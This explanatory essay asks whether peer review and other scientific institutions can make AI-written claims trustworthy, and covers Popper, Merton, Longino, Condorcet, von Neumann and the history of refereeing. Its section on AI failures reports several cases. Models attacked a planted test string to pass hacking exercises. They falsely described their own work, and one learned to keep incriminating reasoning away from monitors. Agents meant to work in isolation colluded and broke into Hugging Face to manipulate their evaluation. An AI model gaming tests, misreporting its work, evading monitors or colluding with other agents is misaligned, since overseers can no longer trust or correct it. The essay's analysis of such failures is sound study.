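# Do peer review and the scientific method offer a model for handling unreliable AI sources?

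## The question and the ideas it depends on

Science, courts of law and encyclopedias all produce fairly reliable knowledge, even though the people who contribute to them make mistakes, exaggerate and sometimes lie. AI systems now contribute too, by answering factual questions, assessing manuscripts and writing whole research papers. They also make mistakes, often in ways that a reader cannot see. The question is whether the arrangements that people built to cope with human error can also make AI-produced claims trustworthy. It belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how groups come to know things, but it is also a practical question for journal editors, judges and AI developers.

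Suppose an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, searches a hospital database and writes a paper. The paper reports, based on 30,000 patient records, that an old blood-pressure drug slows Parkinson's disease by a quarter. A woman whose father has Parkinson's finds the paper online. She cannot obtain the records, could not analyse them if she did, and does not know whether the works it cites exist.

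The philosopher John Hardwig described her position in 1985. He argued that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of others. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) extend his point to AI systems in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* and ask what could justify depending on them in the same way. Even if the paper that reached the woman had come from a university hospital and a known journal, she could not have checked it. She would have relied on what other people had done to check the claim beforehand, and on the consequences for its authors if it proved false.

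### What an institution does to a claim

An epistemic institution is a lasting set of roles, rules and incentives through which a group decides what to accept as true. Journal systems, courts and encyclopedias are examples. They work very differently, but the same five functions recur in them: screening, criticism, replication, correction of the record, and sanction.

| Function | Journal system | Court | Volunteer encyclopedia |
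|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Editors and reviewers decide whether to publish | A judge decides whether the jury may hear the evidence | Editors remove statements that lack a source |
| Criticism | Other researchers publish objections | Opposing counsel cross-examines the witness | Editors dispute a passage on its discussion page |
| Replication | Another team repeats the study with new data | A second expert examines the matter afresh | An editor looks for an independent source |
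| Correction of the record | The journal corrects or retracts the paper | A higher court overturns the judgment | Anyone rewrites the passage |
| Sanction | The author loses standing, grants or a post | Prosecutors charge the witness with perjury | Administrators block the account |

Replication in the strict sense belongs to science, and the court and encyclopedia entries in that row are only its nearest relatives.

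Screening would decide whether the Parkinson's paper enters the record. Journals screen mostly through peer review, in which other specialists assess a piece of research, usually before publication. A reviewer might ask how the agent measured the progress of the disease, or why it left out patients over eighty. But reviewers work from the manuscript, and they miss errors even there. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of them and found 100 citations, spread over 53 papers, that its staff judged to be probably invented. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), three to five expert reviewers had assessed each of those 53 papers. The rate is low, about one paper in a hundred, and GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases, but a few minutes with a search engine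 would normally expose an invented citation.

Criticism starts when someone with relevant knowledge objects to a claim. A neurologist might point out that doctors tend to take frail patients off blood-pressure drugs. The patients who stay on the drug would then be healthier to begin with, and their health would be wrongly attributed to it. Such an objection has little effect if nobody has to answer it. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, takes the requirement to answer objections from the philosopher Helen Longino, who held that a community needs public standards of evaluation and must respond seriously to criticism.

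Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether its result appears again. Reproduction, which takes less work, means rerunning the study's analysis on its original data to see whether the reported numbers come out. Reproduction would expose a figure that the agent had made up, or a bug in its code. It would not answer the neurologist's objection, because the same skewed records would give the same result. Even a replication with Danish records would repeat the mistake if Danish doctors prescribe in the same way. A trial that assigns patients to the drug at random would avoid it.

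If such a trial finds no effect, correcting the record means attaching that result to the original paper and to every later paper that built on it. Törnberg suggests a scientific record that separates the fact that a paper was published from the current status of its claim, and links each correction to the work that depends on the contested finding. For the woman with the sick father, correction may be the most important function, since she might come across the paper three years after the trial.

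The threat of punishment gives people who make claims a reason to be careful. A researcher who invented patients would risk their career, and colleagues who saw the consequences would be warned against doing the same. It is much less clear who loses something when an AI agent invents patients. Törnberg proposes holding an identifiable person or organisation that operates the agent responsible.

### Method, peer review and community

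People who propose science as the model for handling AI claims may have quite different things in mind, and what applies to AI depends on which they mean.

The scientific method is the practice of testing claims against the world. For the Parkinson's claim, that could mean randomly assigning 300 patients to the drug and 300 to a placebo, and measuring their movement for two years. The outcome depends on what the drug does in those patients, regardless of whether a professor or a machine first proposed the idea.

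In peer review, experts read a report and judge whether its account of the work is coherent, complete and consistent with what they know. They may reject a truthful report of a careless study and accept a fabricated report, particularly if it is well written. Journals made peer review routine only in the twentieth century, so a good deal of successful science was done without it.

Science is also a community that works over decades. A drug effect reaches the textbooks after several groups have tested it, rivals have tried to explain it away, and somebody has found a mechanism that fits with the rest of physiology. Most of what people admire in science has been through this process, but a paper from last month has been through almost none of it, even if it passed peer review. So the invented citations at NeurIPS are no argument against clinical trials, and the long record of science doesn't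 show that a single new paper is reliable, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### How AI sources go wrong

An AI source is any AI system whose statements, papers, proofs or reviews people might rely on. These sources fail in several ways, and a check that catches one kind of failure can miss another.

The most familiar failure is the fluent false statement. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from the middle of July 2026. TRT Haber, a Turkish broadcaster, reported in *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* that the answers were generally right. But on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Google's Gemini made a subtler mistake. Asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year,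 it gave 12,210. Full Fact found that the model had correctly subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, but this left the arrivals of 1 August in the count. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that right and outdated answers came in the same confident tone, so readers can't tell from the prose which are right.

Invented references are false statements that are unusually easy to count. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invent a citation. In published papers, however, invented references have become more common. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites an audit of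 biomedical papers by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, which found that one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references across four large collections of papers and estimated that 146,932 non-existent references appeared in 2025 alone, a figure Yin describes as conservative. Journals and preprint servers had caught only a fraction of them.

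The two trends are compatible because the *Lancet* audit stops in February 2026, before the newest models in the retest existed, and many authors use older or cheaper models. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, Maxim Topaz himself made the second point when *Nature* covered the retest, which appeared as a blog post without peer review.

A third weakness is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Earlier models would drop a correct answer when the user pushed back, but Queen and Zou report that this has largely disappeared. The tendency to praise what the user says they prefer has grown stronger. A researcher who says she favors the blood-pressure hypothesis may therefore get a warmer verdict on her analysis than a colleague who mentions doubts about it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use AI systems as critics.

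AI systems also pass tests without doing the task. OpenAI tested models on hacking exercises in which a model proves it has broken in by retrieving a hidden string of text. Its researchers chose the hardest exercises and planted a second string in the system that ran the test, where it was easier to reach but off limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the older model GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on the planted string in 55.4% of cases. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the exercises honestly. OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards and cautions that the absence of attacks here does not establish that the model behaves well elsewhere. The research equivalent would be an agent that must deliver a statistically significant result, tries forty definitions of "disease progression", and reports only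 the one that produces it.

A deceptive system goes further and gives a false account of its own work. OpenAI tests for this by giving models coding tasks and counting the final reports that misstate what the model did, for instance by describing a verification that never took place. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about four times Astra's. When the researchers disabled the search tool, Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra. The tasks were likely to provoke dishonesty, so the rates do not describe ordinary use, and they come from the developer. Less encouragingly, OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating material there. The Parkinson's paper would have the same kind of fault if it included a claim that the agent had confirmed its result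 on a separate group of patients when the agent had run no such check. Reviewers who read only the manuscript would have no way to notice.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and engineering, gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11%. This is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often the model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, not how often it is wrong overall. Carbon's overall score was 54, on a scale from −100 to 100 that adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly,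 and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took the 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable. On this arithmetic, most of the shortfall comes from questions where the model lacked the answer and did not guess, which institutions can handle much more easily than wrong answers. However, a test of factual recall has little bearing on whether a 40-page analysis is sound.

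These figures also go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou retested 50 published findings about language models. By September 2026, 22 had largely vanished, 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had grown stronger. A journal that designs its checks around invented references may find in two years that the models then in use no longer invent them.

### Two uses of the model

Applying scientific institutions to AI can mean two projects. In one, existing human institutions receive claims from machines, as when a medical journal gets the Parkinson's paper or a court gets an AI-written expert report. People still judge the claims, which is difficult because the rules assume human authors. AI agents remove two conditions that Törnberg identifies. Research used to take long effort, which limited how much reviewers had to read, and professional reputation gave authors a reason to review in return.

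Marchal and colleagues propose that AI agents present their claims in a form people can judge. An agent should give the evidence for its conclusion, the tools it used and the conditions under which the conclusion would fail, so that people can examine these much as they would the methods section of a paper. They concede that the reasoning current models write out is often a plausible justification for an answer the model had already reached.

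The other project builds new institutions whose members are AI agents. Agents4Science and aiXiv already let AI systems act as authors and reviewers. MoltJournal, which Törnberg designed and runs, goes further in changing the rules. Operators earn credits when their agents review adequately and spend credits when they submit, the journal records which model produced each contribution, and a public log holds every decision. So far Törnberg has offered a design and a programme of experiments, but no results. The approach is attractive because researchers could put identical populations of agents under different rules and compare the outcomes, which nobody can do with human scientists.

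Such populations also make their own rules. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided the work among themselves. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how their evaluation worked. They used their cooperation and shared conventions to manipulate the test.

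People answer this question in four ways. Some say that reliability comes from the system rather than its members, so the Parkinson's claim deserves belief once it has survived the same criticism and replication as any other claim. Others say that peer review never did the job people credit it with, and that applying it to machines would extend a weak filter. A third group objects that the human system depends on holding sources to account, which nobody can do with an AI because it has no career or reputation of its own to lose. A fourth group says that the source matters little and that people should check the claim directly, by running the trial, rerunning the code or verifying the proof.

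## The case that reliability comes from the system and not its members

People who hold this position expect the checks around a source to catch most of its errors, as they believe such checks already do for human scientists, witnesses and reporters. They do not expect AI systems to become so honest or careful that readers could trust them without checking. Writers first worked out this idea with only people in mind, long before AI existed.

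### Criticism as a public practice

The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic case for this position in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). In the passage reprinted in *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), he argued that science owes its objectivity to the "friendly-hostile co-operation" of scientists, not to their individual efforts to be objective. A scientist may be convinced that his theory is unassailable, but his competitors will treat that as a challenge. When they disagree, they appeal to public experience, meaning observations and experiments that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat.

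Popper illustrated this in the same chapter with a scientific Robinson Crusoe, who builds laboratories on his island and writes papers whose results happen to match those of scientists at home. Popper would not call this science, because Crusoe has nobody to check his results, correct the prejudices that come from his particular history, or make him explain his work to someone who has not done it. The agent that wrote the Parkinson's paper is in much the same position until somebody else examines its work, and so is a professor who works alone. But Popper's account also requires that others can repeat the observation. Outsiders cannot repeat the Parkinson's analysis, whether an agent or a person carried it out, because hospitals keep patient records confidential.

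The sociologist Robert Merton came to a similar view by asking why scientists seemed to commit so little fraud. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists are more honest than other people, and if anything, the race to be first gives them extra reason to cheat. He thought a more likely explanation was that scientists know other experts can verify their results. On this account, the institution restrains people who have the usual motives to cheat. Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, likewise reads what Merton called disinterestedness as a feature of the institution and not a personal trait.

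Disinterestedness is one of four norms that Merton identified. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever its source. A journal that followed it would not reject the Parkinson's paper because a machine wrote it, or accept it because the machine came from a famous company. What Merton called "communism" means that findings belong to the community and that researchers must communicate them fully. A developer that keeps secret how its model reached a result violates this norm. The fourth norm, organised scepticism, matters most here. It requires scientists to suspend judgement on a claim until they have examined it against logic and evidence. Because the community expects this of everyone, scrutiny of a claim doesn't depend on one reader happening to be suspicious.

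Merton inferred these norms from what scientists praise and condemn, so they describe the profession's ideals better than its daily conduct, and he offered no count of fraud cases. He argued that scientists behave well because they answer to other scientists. But when they deal mainly with lay people, they have more reason to evade the norms, since lay people often cannot tell a genuine claim to authority from a spurious one. Most people consult AI sources as lay people. If the woman whose father has Parkinson's asks a chatbot about the drug, no expert checks the answer before she reads it.

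Helen Longino, the philosopher whose demand for responsive criticism Törnberg adopts, spelled out what a community needs if criticism is to work. She set out four conditions in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and revised them in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002):

- The community has recognised forums for criticism, and values criticism nearly as much as original research.
- Its members respond to criticism, and their beliefs change over time as a result.
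- They share public standards, so that a critic can appeal to something the author also accepts.
- They treat one another as intellectual equals, tempered by differences in competence, so that a view does not win because its holders have more power.

Longino sets these conditions because evidence supports a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, and people rarely notice their own. The Parkinson's agent assumed that patients who stay on the drug resemble those who stop. A neurologist who knows how doctors treat frail patients can see the assumption at once. AI agents could easily exchange objections, which would meet Longino's demand for forums. Her demand for response is harder to meet. An agent that gives in to every objection fails it, as does one that ignores them all, because the quality of the objection makes no difference to either. Equality is also hard to achieve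 when one operator can send a thousand copies of the same agent into a discussion.

Boaz Miller (2024), in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, collects several arguments for a stronger thesis, that whether someone knows a thing may depend on what other members of the community have or have done. One argument, which draws on Longino, is that even an open-minded person cannot shed all their biases alone, so a hypothesis must go through communal criticism before anyone's belief in it is justified enough to count as knowledge. Another is that some claims rest on more evidence than any individual could review. Miller also notes that philosophers of science care less about what a scientist privately believes than about what the scientist publicly accepts for the sake of research. If what counts is the public claim and what the community does with it, nobody has to settle whether a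 language model believes anything before applying these arguments to AI.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber gave a psychological reason to expect criticism to work. In a 2011 article and in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argued that human reasoning evolved to persuade others and to evaluate their arguments. People settle for weak arguments for their own side but judge other people's arguments more strictly. Mercier tested this in 2016 with Emmanuel Trouche and other colleagues. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. The researchers then presented one of these answers, with its argument, as if it were another person's. Among the participants who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument.

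Groups can benefit from this a great deal. In a well-known puzzle, people must choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". Only about one person in ten solves it alone. When David Moshman and Molly Geil let small groups discuss it in 1998, three-quarters of the groups found the answer. But people recognise the solution once someone explains it, so a group needs only one member who sees it. A claim about a drug's effect on Parkinson's disease can't be confirmed that way. Mercier and Sperber's asymmetry is also a finding about human minds, and Queen and Zou's retest showed that language models have grown readier to praise what the user says they prefer, which makes them worse critics.

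Jonathan Rauch, an American journalist, extended the argument beyond science in *The Constitution of Knowledge* (2021). He describes scholars, journalists, lawyers and parts of government as a single network that follows two rules. The first is that nobody gets the final say, so every claim remains open to challenge. The second is that nobody has personal authority, so a check should give the same result whoever performs it and whoever made the claim. His title alludes to the American founders, who expected politicians to be ambitious and so set them against one another. Taken literally, the second rule leaves no reason to treat a machine's claim differently from a professor's. But Rauch devotes much of the book to campaigns that flood the network with falsehoods, so he does not think it can cope with everything people put into it.

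### Combining unreliable judges

Mathematicians have shown when a group can be more reliable than its members. The oldest result comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers. He assumed that each member is right more often than not and that their errors are independent, meaning one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority is right more often than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

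Suppose three researchers each have a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a drug works. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. For any odd number *n* of members, each right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct majority is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

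where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*.

| Each member is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 51% of the time | 51.5% | 53% | 58% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 25% | 2% |

The theorem works in reverse in the bottom row, where members are wrong more often than right. Adding such members makes the group worse, and a large group is almost certain to be wrong. The middle row shows that a slight advantage over guessing helps little unless the group is very large.

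A source must pass this test on each question separately, so overall accuracy well above half is not enough. Imagine an AI source that is right 90% of the time on ninety routine questions and 40% of the time on ten hard ones, which makes 85% overall. If eleven such sources with independent errors decided by majority vote, they would get nearly all the routine questions right, and their overall accuracy would rise to about 92%. But their accuracy on the hard questions would fall from 40% to 25%. Someone who looked only at the overall score would miss that voting had made the answers worse on the questions where people most need help.

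Independence is just as hard to achieve. If eleven agents analyse the same hospital records and none accounts for the fact that doctors take frail patients off the drug, their agreement is hardly better evidence than one agent's conclusion.

The theorem also leaves out much of what Popper and Longino valued, because it describes people who vote without talking. That is a reasonable model of reviewers who submit separate reports or teams that replicate a study, but in a discussion one person with the right objection can outweigh ten who missed it. Discussion also makes errors less independent, since people may adopt one another's mistakes. Törnberg points to formal models in which more communication leads a community to agree too early. An institution therefore needs its members to judge separately at some stages and to argue at others.

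Condorcet assumed that someone counts the votes correctly. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). He asked how engineers could build a dependable computer if every component sometimes fails, including the components that compare the others' results.

One of his building blocks takes three inputs and passes on the value that at least two of them share. Suppose each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The comparing component itself fails with probability ε, so the chance that the output is wrong is

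ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If three inputs are each wrong 10% of the time and the component that compares them fails 1% of the time, the output is wrong 3.7% of the time. Combining three such outputs in the same way reduces the error to 1.4%. Further layers bring it to slightly above 1%, but never below the failure rate of the component that makes the final comparison. If the comparing components fail more than one time in six, extra layers push the error towards 50%, which is no better than chance.

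To get past this limit, von Neumann carried every signal on a bundle of parallel lines, repeated the operation on all of them, and restored agreement within the bundle after each step. The method needed very large bundles. With components that fail once in 200 operations, bundles of 1,000 lines still gave a wrong result nearly 3% of the time. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 copies of everything to run for eight hours between errors.

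So a reliable system can be built entirely from unreliable parts, including the checkers. Applied loosely to journals, the result suggests that the reviewers' own error rate limits what another round of the same kind of review can achieve. AI might make the approach more practical, because no journal could hire 14,000 reviewers for a paper, but running an AI reviewer many times is cheap. But copies of one model share its weaknesses, and von Neumann's calculation assumes that components fail independently.

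### Proposals for AI

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, was among the earlier writers who tried to turn these ideas into designs for AI. *The Open Agency Model* (2023) proposes using powerful AI as an organisation rather than as an individual mind. It copies screening and criticism by having some systems propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose among the plans. Further systems would carry out limited tasks. *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) argues that developers could make it hard for such systems to conspire, for example by giving them different training and limiting their communication.

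*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, focuses on what AI systems assert. It proposes a standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. One kind of institution would test systems before release, and another would judge disputed statements afterwards. The proposal copies screening and sanction, though it screens whole systems rather than each claim. Evans and colleagues warn that a government or company that captured the judging body could use it for censorship.

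Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) put forward the boldest version of this position in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. (James Evans is a sociologist and not part of the *Truthful AI* group.) Developers usually make AI systems behave well by training them towards outputs that people rate highly. Evans and his colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and argue that it cannot work for billions of agents. They want to replace it with "institutional alignment", which relies on lasting roles and norms. A courtroom functions, they write, because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined slots, whoever occupies them. In the same way, an agent's identity would matter less than its ability to perform its role.

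The proposal deals mostly with government. A labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI could check whether a risk assessment by the executive branch's AI meets constitutional standards. People would still hold some of the roles. The proposal copies screening and criticism from science, with auditors as the reviewers, but it offers little on replication or on what happens to an agent that performs its role badly.

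As evidence that social organisation improves machine reasoning, Evans and colleagues cite an earlier study of the models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which two of them conducted with others. They report that the models' written reasoning contains arguments among distinct perspectives that question and correct one another, and that encouraging such exchanges accounts for part of the models' advantage on hard problems. Developers had not trained the models to do this; the behaviour appeared when they rewarded only correct answers. The finding fits Mercier and Sperber's view of reasoning, but all the perspectives come from a single model, so it supports the idea that a model does better when it questions itself. The paper does not test whether separate agents can keep one another honest under a set of rules.

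The courtroom example is also weaker than it looks, because courts restrict who can fill each role. Judges need legal training and must step aside if they have an interest in the case, lawyers can lose their licences, and both sides can object to biased jurors. Which judge hears a case matters little only once these checks are in place. Few people would trust a trial in which the same person was prosecutor, defence lawyer and judge, which is roughly what happens when one model plays all three parts.

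Törnberg pays more attention to such problems. He derives seven principles from research on human institutions:

1. Agents that benefit from common resources should contribute to them.
2. Authority should be accountable, and open to challenge.
3. Institutions should separate functions that need different standards.
4. They should protect diverse and independent judgements.
5. They should build in criticism and correction.
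6. People should set the goals, and agents should have freedom in how they pursue them.
7. Institutions should study the effects of their rules and revise them.

Some of these principles lead to rules quite unlike those of most journals. Under the third, reviewers would decide whether the evidence supports a claim, and a separate process would judge the claim's importance. A careful study that found no effect of the blood-pressure drug could then enter the record as easily as one that found a large effect. Under the fourth, editors would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models. Reviewers would each record a verdict before seeing the others' and discuss the work afterwards, which is a sensible way to resolve the conflict between independence and criticism.

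Törnberg's principles cover all five functions. Editors and reviewers screen papers and criticise them, replications earn rewards, the record changes when a finding fails, and authority depends on past performance. He also lists ways each rule could go wrong. Agents may write superficial reviews to collect credits, or their operators may agree to favour one another. If editors earn authority by performing well on some measure, they may conform to whatever it rewards. Appeals may only repeat the bias of the original decision.

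Above all, Törnberg warns against assuming that principles drawn from human institutions will work for agents. People have lasting identities and reputations, while an operator can copy or replace an agent, and agents may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways. He therefore treats the principles as hypotheses. MoltJournal, his journal for AI agents, implements the first five as machine-readable rules. He proposes experiments that give agents either manuscripts with known errors or problems whose answers can be verified independently.

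Marchal and colleagues agree that institutions help make a source trustworthy. Human experts owe part of their credibility to peer review, rewards for truthfulness and penalties for dishonesty, and AI agents would need comparable support. Unlike Evans and colleagues, they also set requirements for the agent itself. It must be demonstrably competent in its field, distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and expose its claims to refutation. It must also behave as an intellectually honest person would, admitting what it does not know and revising its conclusions when new evidence appears. They leave open whether such an agent has anything like a human mind, because reliable behaviour would serve the same purpose.

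Marchal and colleagues propose building technical and social institutions around these AI agents. Each agent would carry cryptographic credentials that identify its developer or owner, the model it runs on and its main training data, and signed records would show where each piece of information came from. If two agents contradicted each other, a third could examine their logs, decide between them and log its own decision for others to audit. Libraries and universities would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", human-vetted collections that both agents and people could use as a reference. Developers would publicly retract outputs that proved false. Marchal and colleagues concede that records of who made what could also be used for surveillance.

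The agent that settles disputes can also be wrong, which raises von Neumann's problem again. A log helps only if someone competent reads it. Provenance has a similar limit. A perfect chain of signatures could show that the Parkinson's agent used the hospital's records and ran the analysis it described, but its conclusion would still be false if the frail patients had dropped out of the comparison.

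The proposals differ considerably in how much of an institution they try to reproduce:

| Proposal | Functions it copies | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's open agencies | Screening, criticism | Separate systems propose and criticise plans, and people choose |
| *Truthful AI* | Screening, sanction | One body tests systems before release, and another judges disputed statements |
| Evans and colleagues | Screening, criticism | AI auditors examine the decisions of other AI systems |
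| Törnberg | All five | Agents review, replicate and correct under rules that researchers can vary |
| Marchal and colleagues | Screening, criticism, correction | Agents must meet set standards, leave records for audit, and have false outputs retracted |

### How far the argument reaches

The position is right that a system can be reliable even when its sources are fallible. Condorcet and von Neumann proved this for certain kinds of system, and the success of science suggests that it can also hold for much messier ones. Yet people often dismiss AI sources for making mistakes or having no concern for truth, while trusting science, whose members also make mistakes and sometimes care more about their careers.

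But these results show only that poor members could form a good system if their errors were independent, the checkers were good enough, and someone acted on what the checkers found. They don't show that any existing journal or court meets these conditions, even for human authors, or that an institution that meets them for people would still do so once AI agents joined. A journal may catch most human errors because its reviewers know from experience where human authors tend to make mistakes, but an AI agent may make mistakes where no reviewer thinks to look.

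Von Neumann's components fail at random. They don't cheat by trying to learn how the comparison works in order to defeat it, which is roughly what the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Human institutions deal with cheats partly by giving people opposing interests, so that a rival gains by exposing a false result. A designer of AI agents would have to make sure that their interests really are opposed, because two agents assigned to be author and critic may still cooperate if both do better when the paper passes.

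A final objection is that the system still depends on honest members. John Hardwig, whose earlier account of dependence on experts applies to the woman with the sick father, argued in a 1991 essay that reforming scientific institutions can reduce reliance on the character of those who testify but cannot remove it. A reviewer cannot watch every experiment, so at some point someone has to believe that the patients existed and that the measurements in the table are the ones the researchers took. Marchal and colleagues draw on the same essay when they ask for honest agents as well as good institutions. If Hardwig is right, better institutions can lower but not eliminate the standard of honesty that each AI source must meet, and that standard will be highest for work that nobody else can inspect.

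## The case that peer review never did the job it is credited with

Some critics accept that a scientific community can correct its members' errors, but doubt that peer review has much to do with it. They point out that journals adopted peer review late, and mostly for reasons other than catching mistakes. When researchers eventually tested how many mistakes reviewers catch, the reviewers did poorly. If the critics are right, readers will trust peer-reviewed papers written by AI more than they should.

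### What refereeing was first for

Henry Oldenburg, who started the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665, kept such tight control over the journal that people sometimes called him its author. Many scientists believe that peer review is as old as the scientific journal, and the usual story is that Oldenburg asked experts which papers he should print. In *Peer Review*, the historian Melinda Baldwin (2020) traces this story to a 1971 article by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton, who had misunderstood or misdated some of Oldenburg's letters.

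Learned societies did vet what appeared under their names. Members of the Académie des Sciences in Paris examined one another's publications, and in 1731 the Edinburgh Medical Society told readers that it sent each submission to the members who knew most about the subject. But the societies were mainly protecting their reputations, and many also wanted to keep out anything seditious or heretical. A member of good standing could expect his colleagues to approve his work with little objection.

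Written referee reports go back to 1831, when the English polymath William Whewell proposed that two fellows of the Royal Society report on each paper submitted to the *Transactions*, and that the Society publish their signed reports to encourage discussion. He and the mathematician John Lubbock took the first paper, disagreed sharply about it, and struggled to write a report that both would sign. Within a few years the Society had stopped printing reports and used them privately to decide what to publish. According to Baldwin's *In referees we trust?* (Physics Today, 2017), societies wanted referees to keep obviously embarrassing papers out of print. Authors remained responsible for the contents and did not see the reports.

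Scientists began to expect more of referees towards the end of the nineteenth century. Csiszar (2018) points out in *The Scientific Journal* that journals were marginal to science around 1800, when academies and societies dominated it. By 1900 researchers needed articles in reputable journals to get credit for their work, and people complained that too many of these articles were bad. The physiologist Michael Foster compared the bad ones to sewage in a pure stream. Referees had until then advised editors, but now they seemed responsible for the quality of the whole literature.

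Even so, many leading journals did without referees. The Académie decided in 1835 not to ask for reports on papers for its new *Comptes rendus*, because the reports would delay publication. *Nature* left decisions to its editors. In 1936 the editor of *Physical Review* sent Albert Einstein an anonymous critical report on a paper. Einstein replied that he had not authorised anyone to show the manuscript to specialists, and took it elsewhere. The journal had published his famous paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on quantum mechanics without consulting a referee.

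*Nature* began to require outside review only in 1973, under its editor David Davies. According to Works in Progress' *Real peer review*, Davies wanted to avoid conflicts of interest and make the journal respectable worldwide. Before 1973, *Nature*'s editors often skipped review for papers written or recommended by scientists they trusted, as Baldwin (2015) describes in *Credibility, peer review, and Nature, 1945–1990*. They published James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA without outside review. *From mouthpiece of an emerging specialty to voice for high-quality research* recounts that *The Lancet* introduced peer review in 1976, but its editors still insisted in 1989 that reviewers were there to advise, not to decide.

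One reason for the change was workload. The number of papers grew quickly after the Second World War, and the board of *Science* complained in the 1950s that refereeing hundreds of them was a poor use of its time. Baldwin gives more weight to a dispute over public money. In 1975 members of Congress attacked the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, for supporting projects they considered frivolous. One demanded that the foundation publish its referees' names and reports. At the hearings that followed, witnesses defended review by colleagues as indispensable, and one called it an integral part of the scientific method. The foundation kept its referees anonymous and promised to give their opinions more weight. So peer review came to stand for sound science partly because scientists needed an argument for keeping control of research funding, at a time when nobody had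 measured how many errors it caught.

This history shows that science can work without peer review. It is weaker evidence about what review contributes now, because a practice can prove useful for a purpose its inventors did not intend. An editor in 1900 could also know most of the people in a field, which few editors can today. The report that angered Einstein was also correct. He had argued that gravitational waves do not exist, and the referee, the physicist Howard Robertson, had found a mistake. Einstein reversed the conclusion before the paper appeared in another journal.

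### How many errors reviewers find

The most direct way to test reviewers is to give them a paper with known errors. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, took a paper the journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report mentioned two on average. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* recounts that only 10% of the reviewers found four or more, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers or requiring reviewers to sign their reports made no clear difference.

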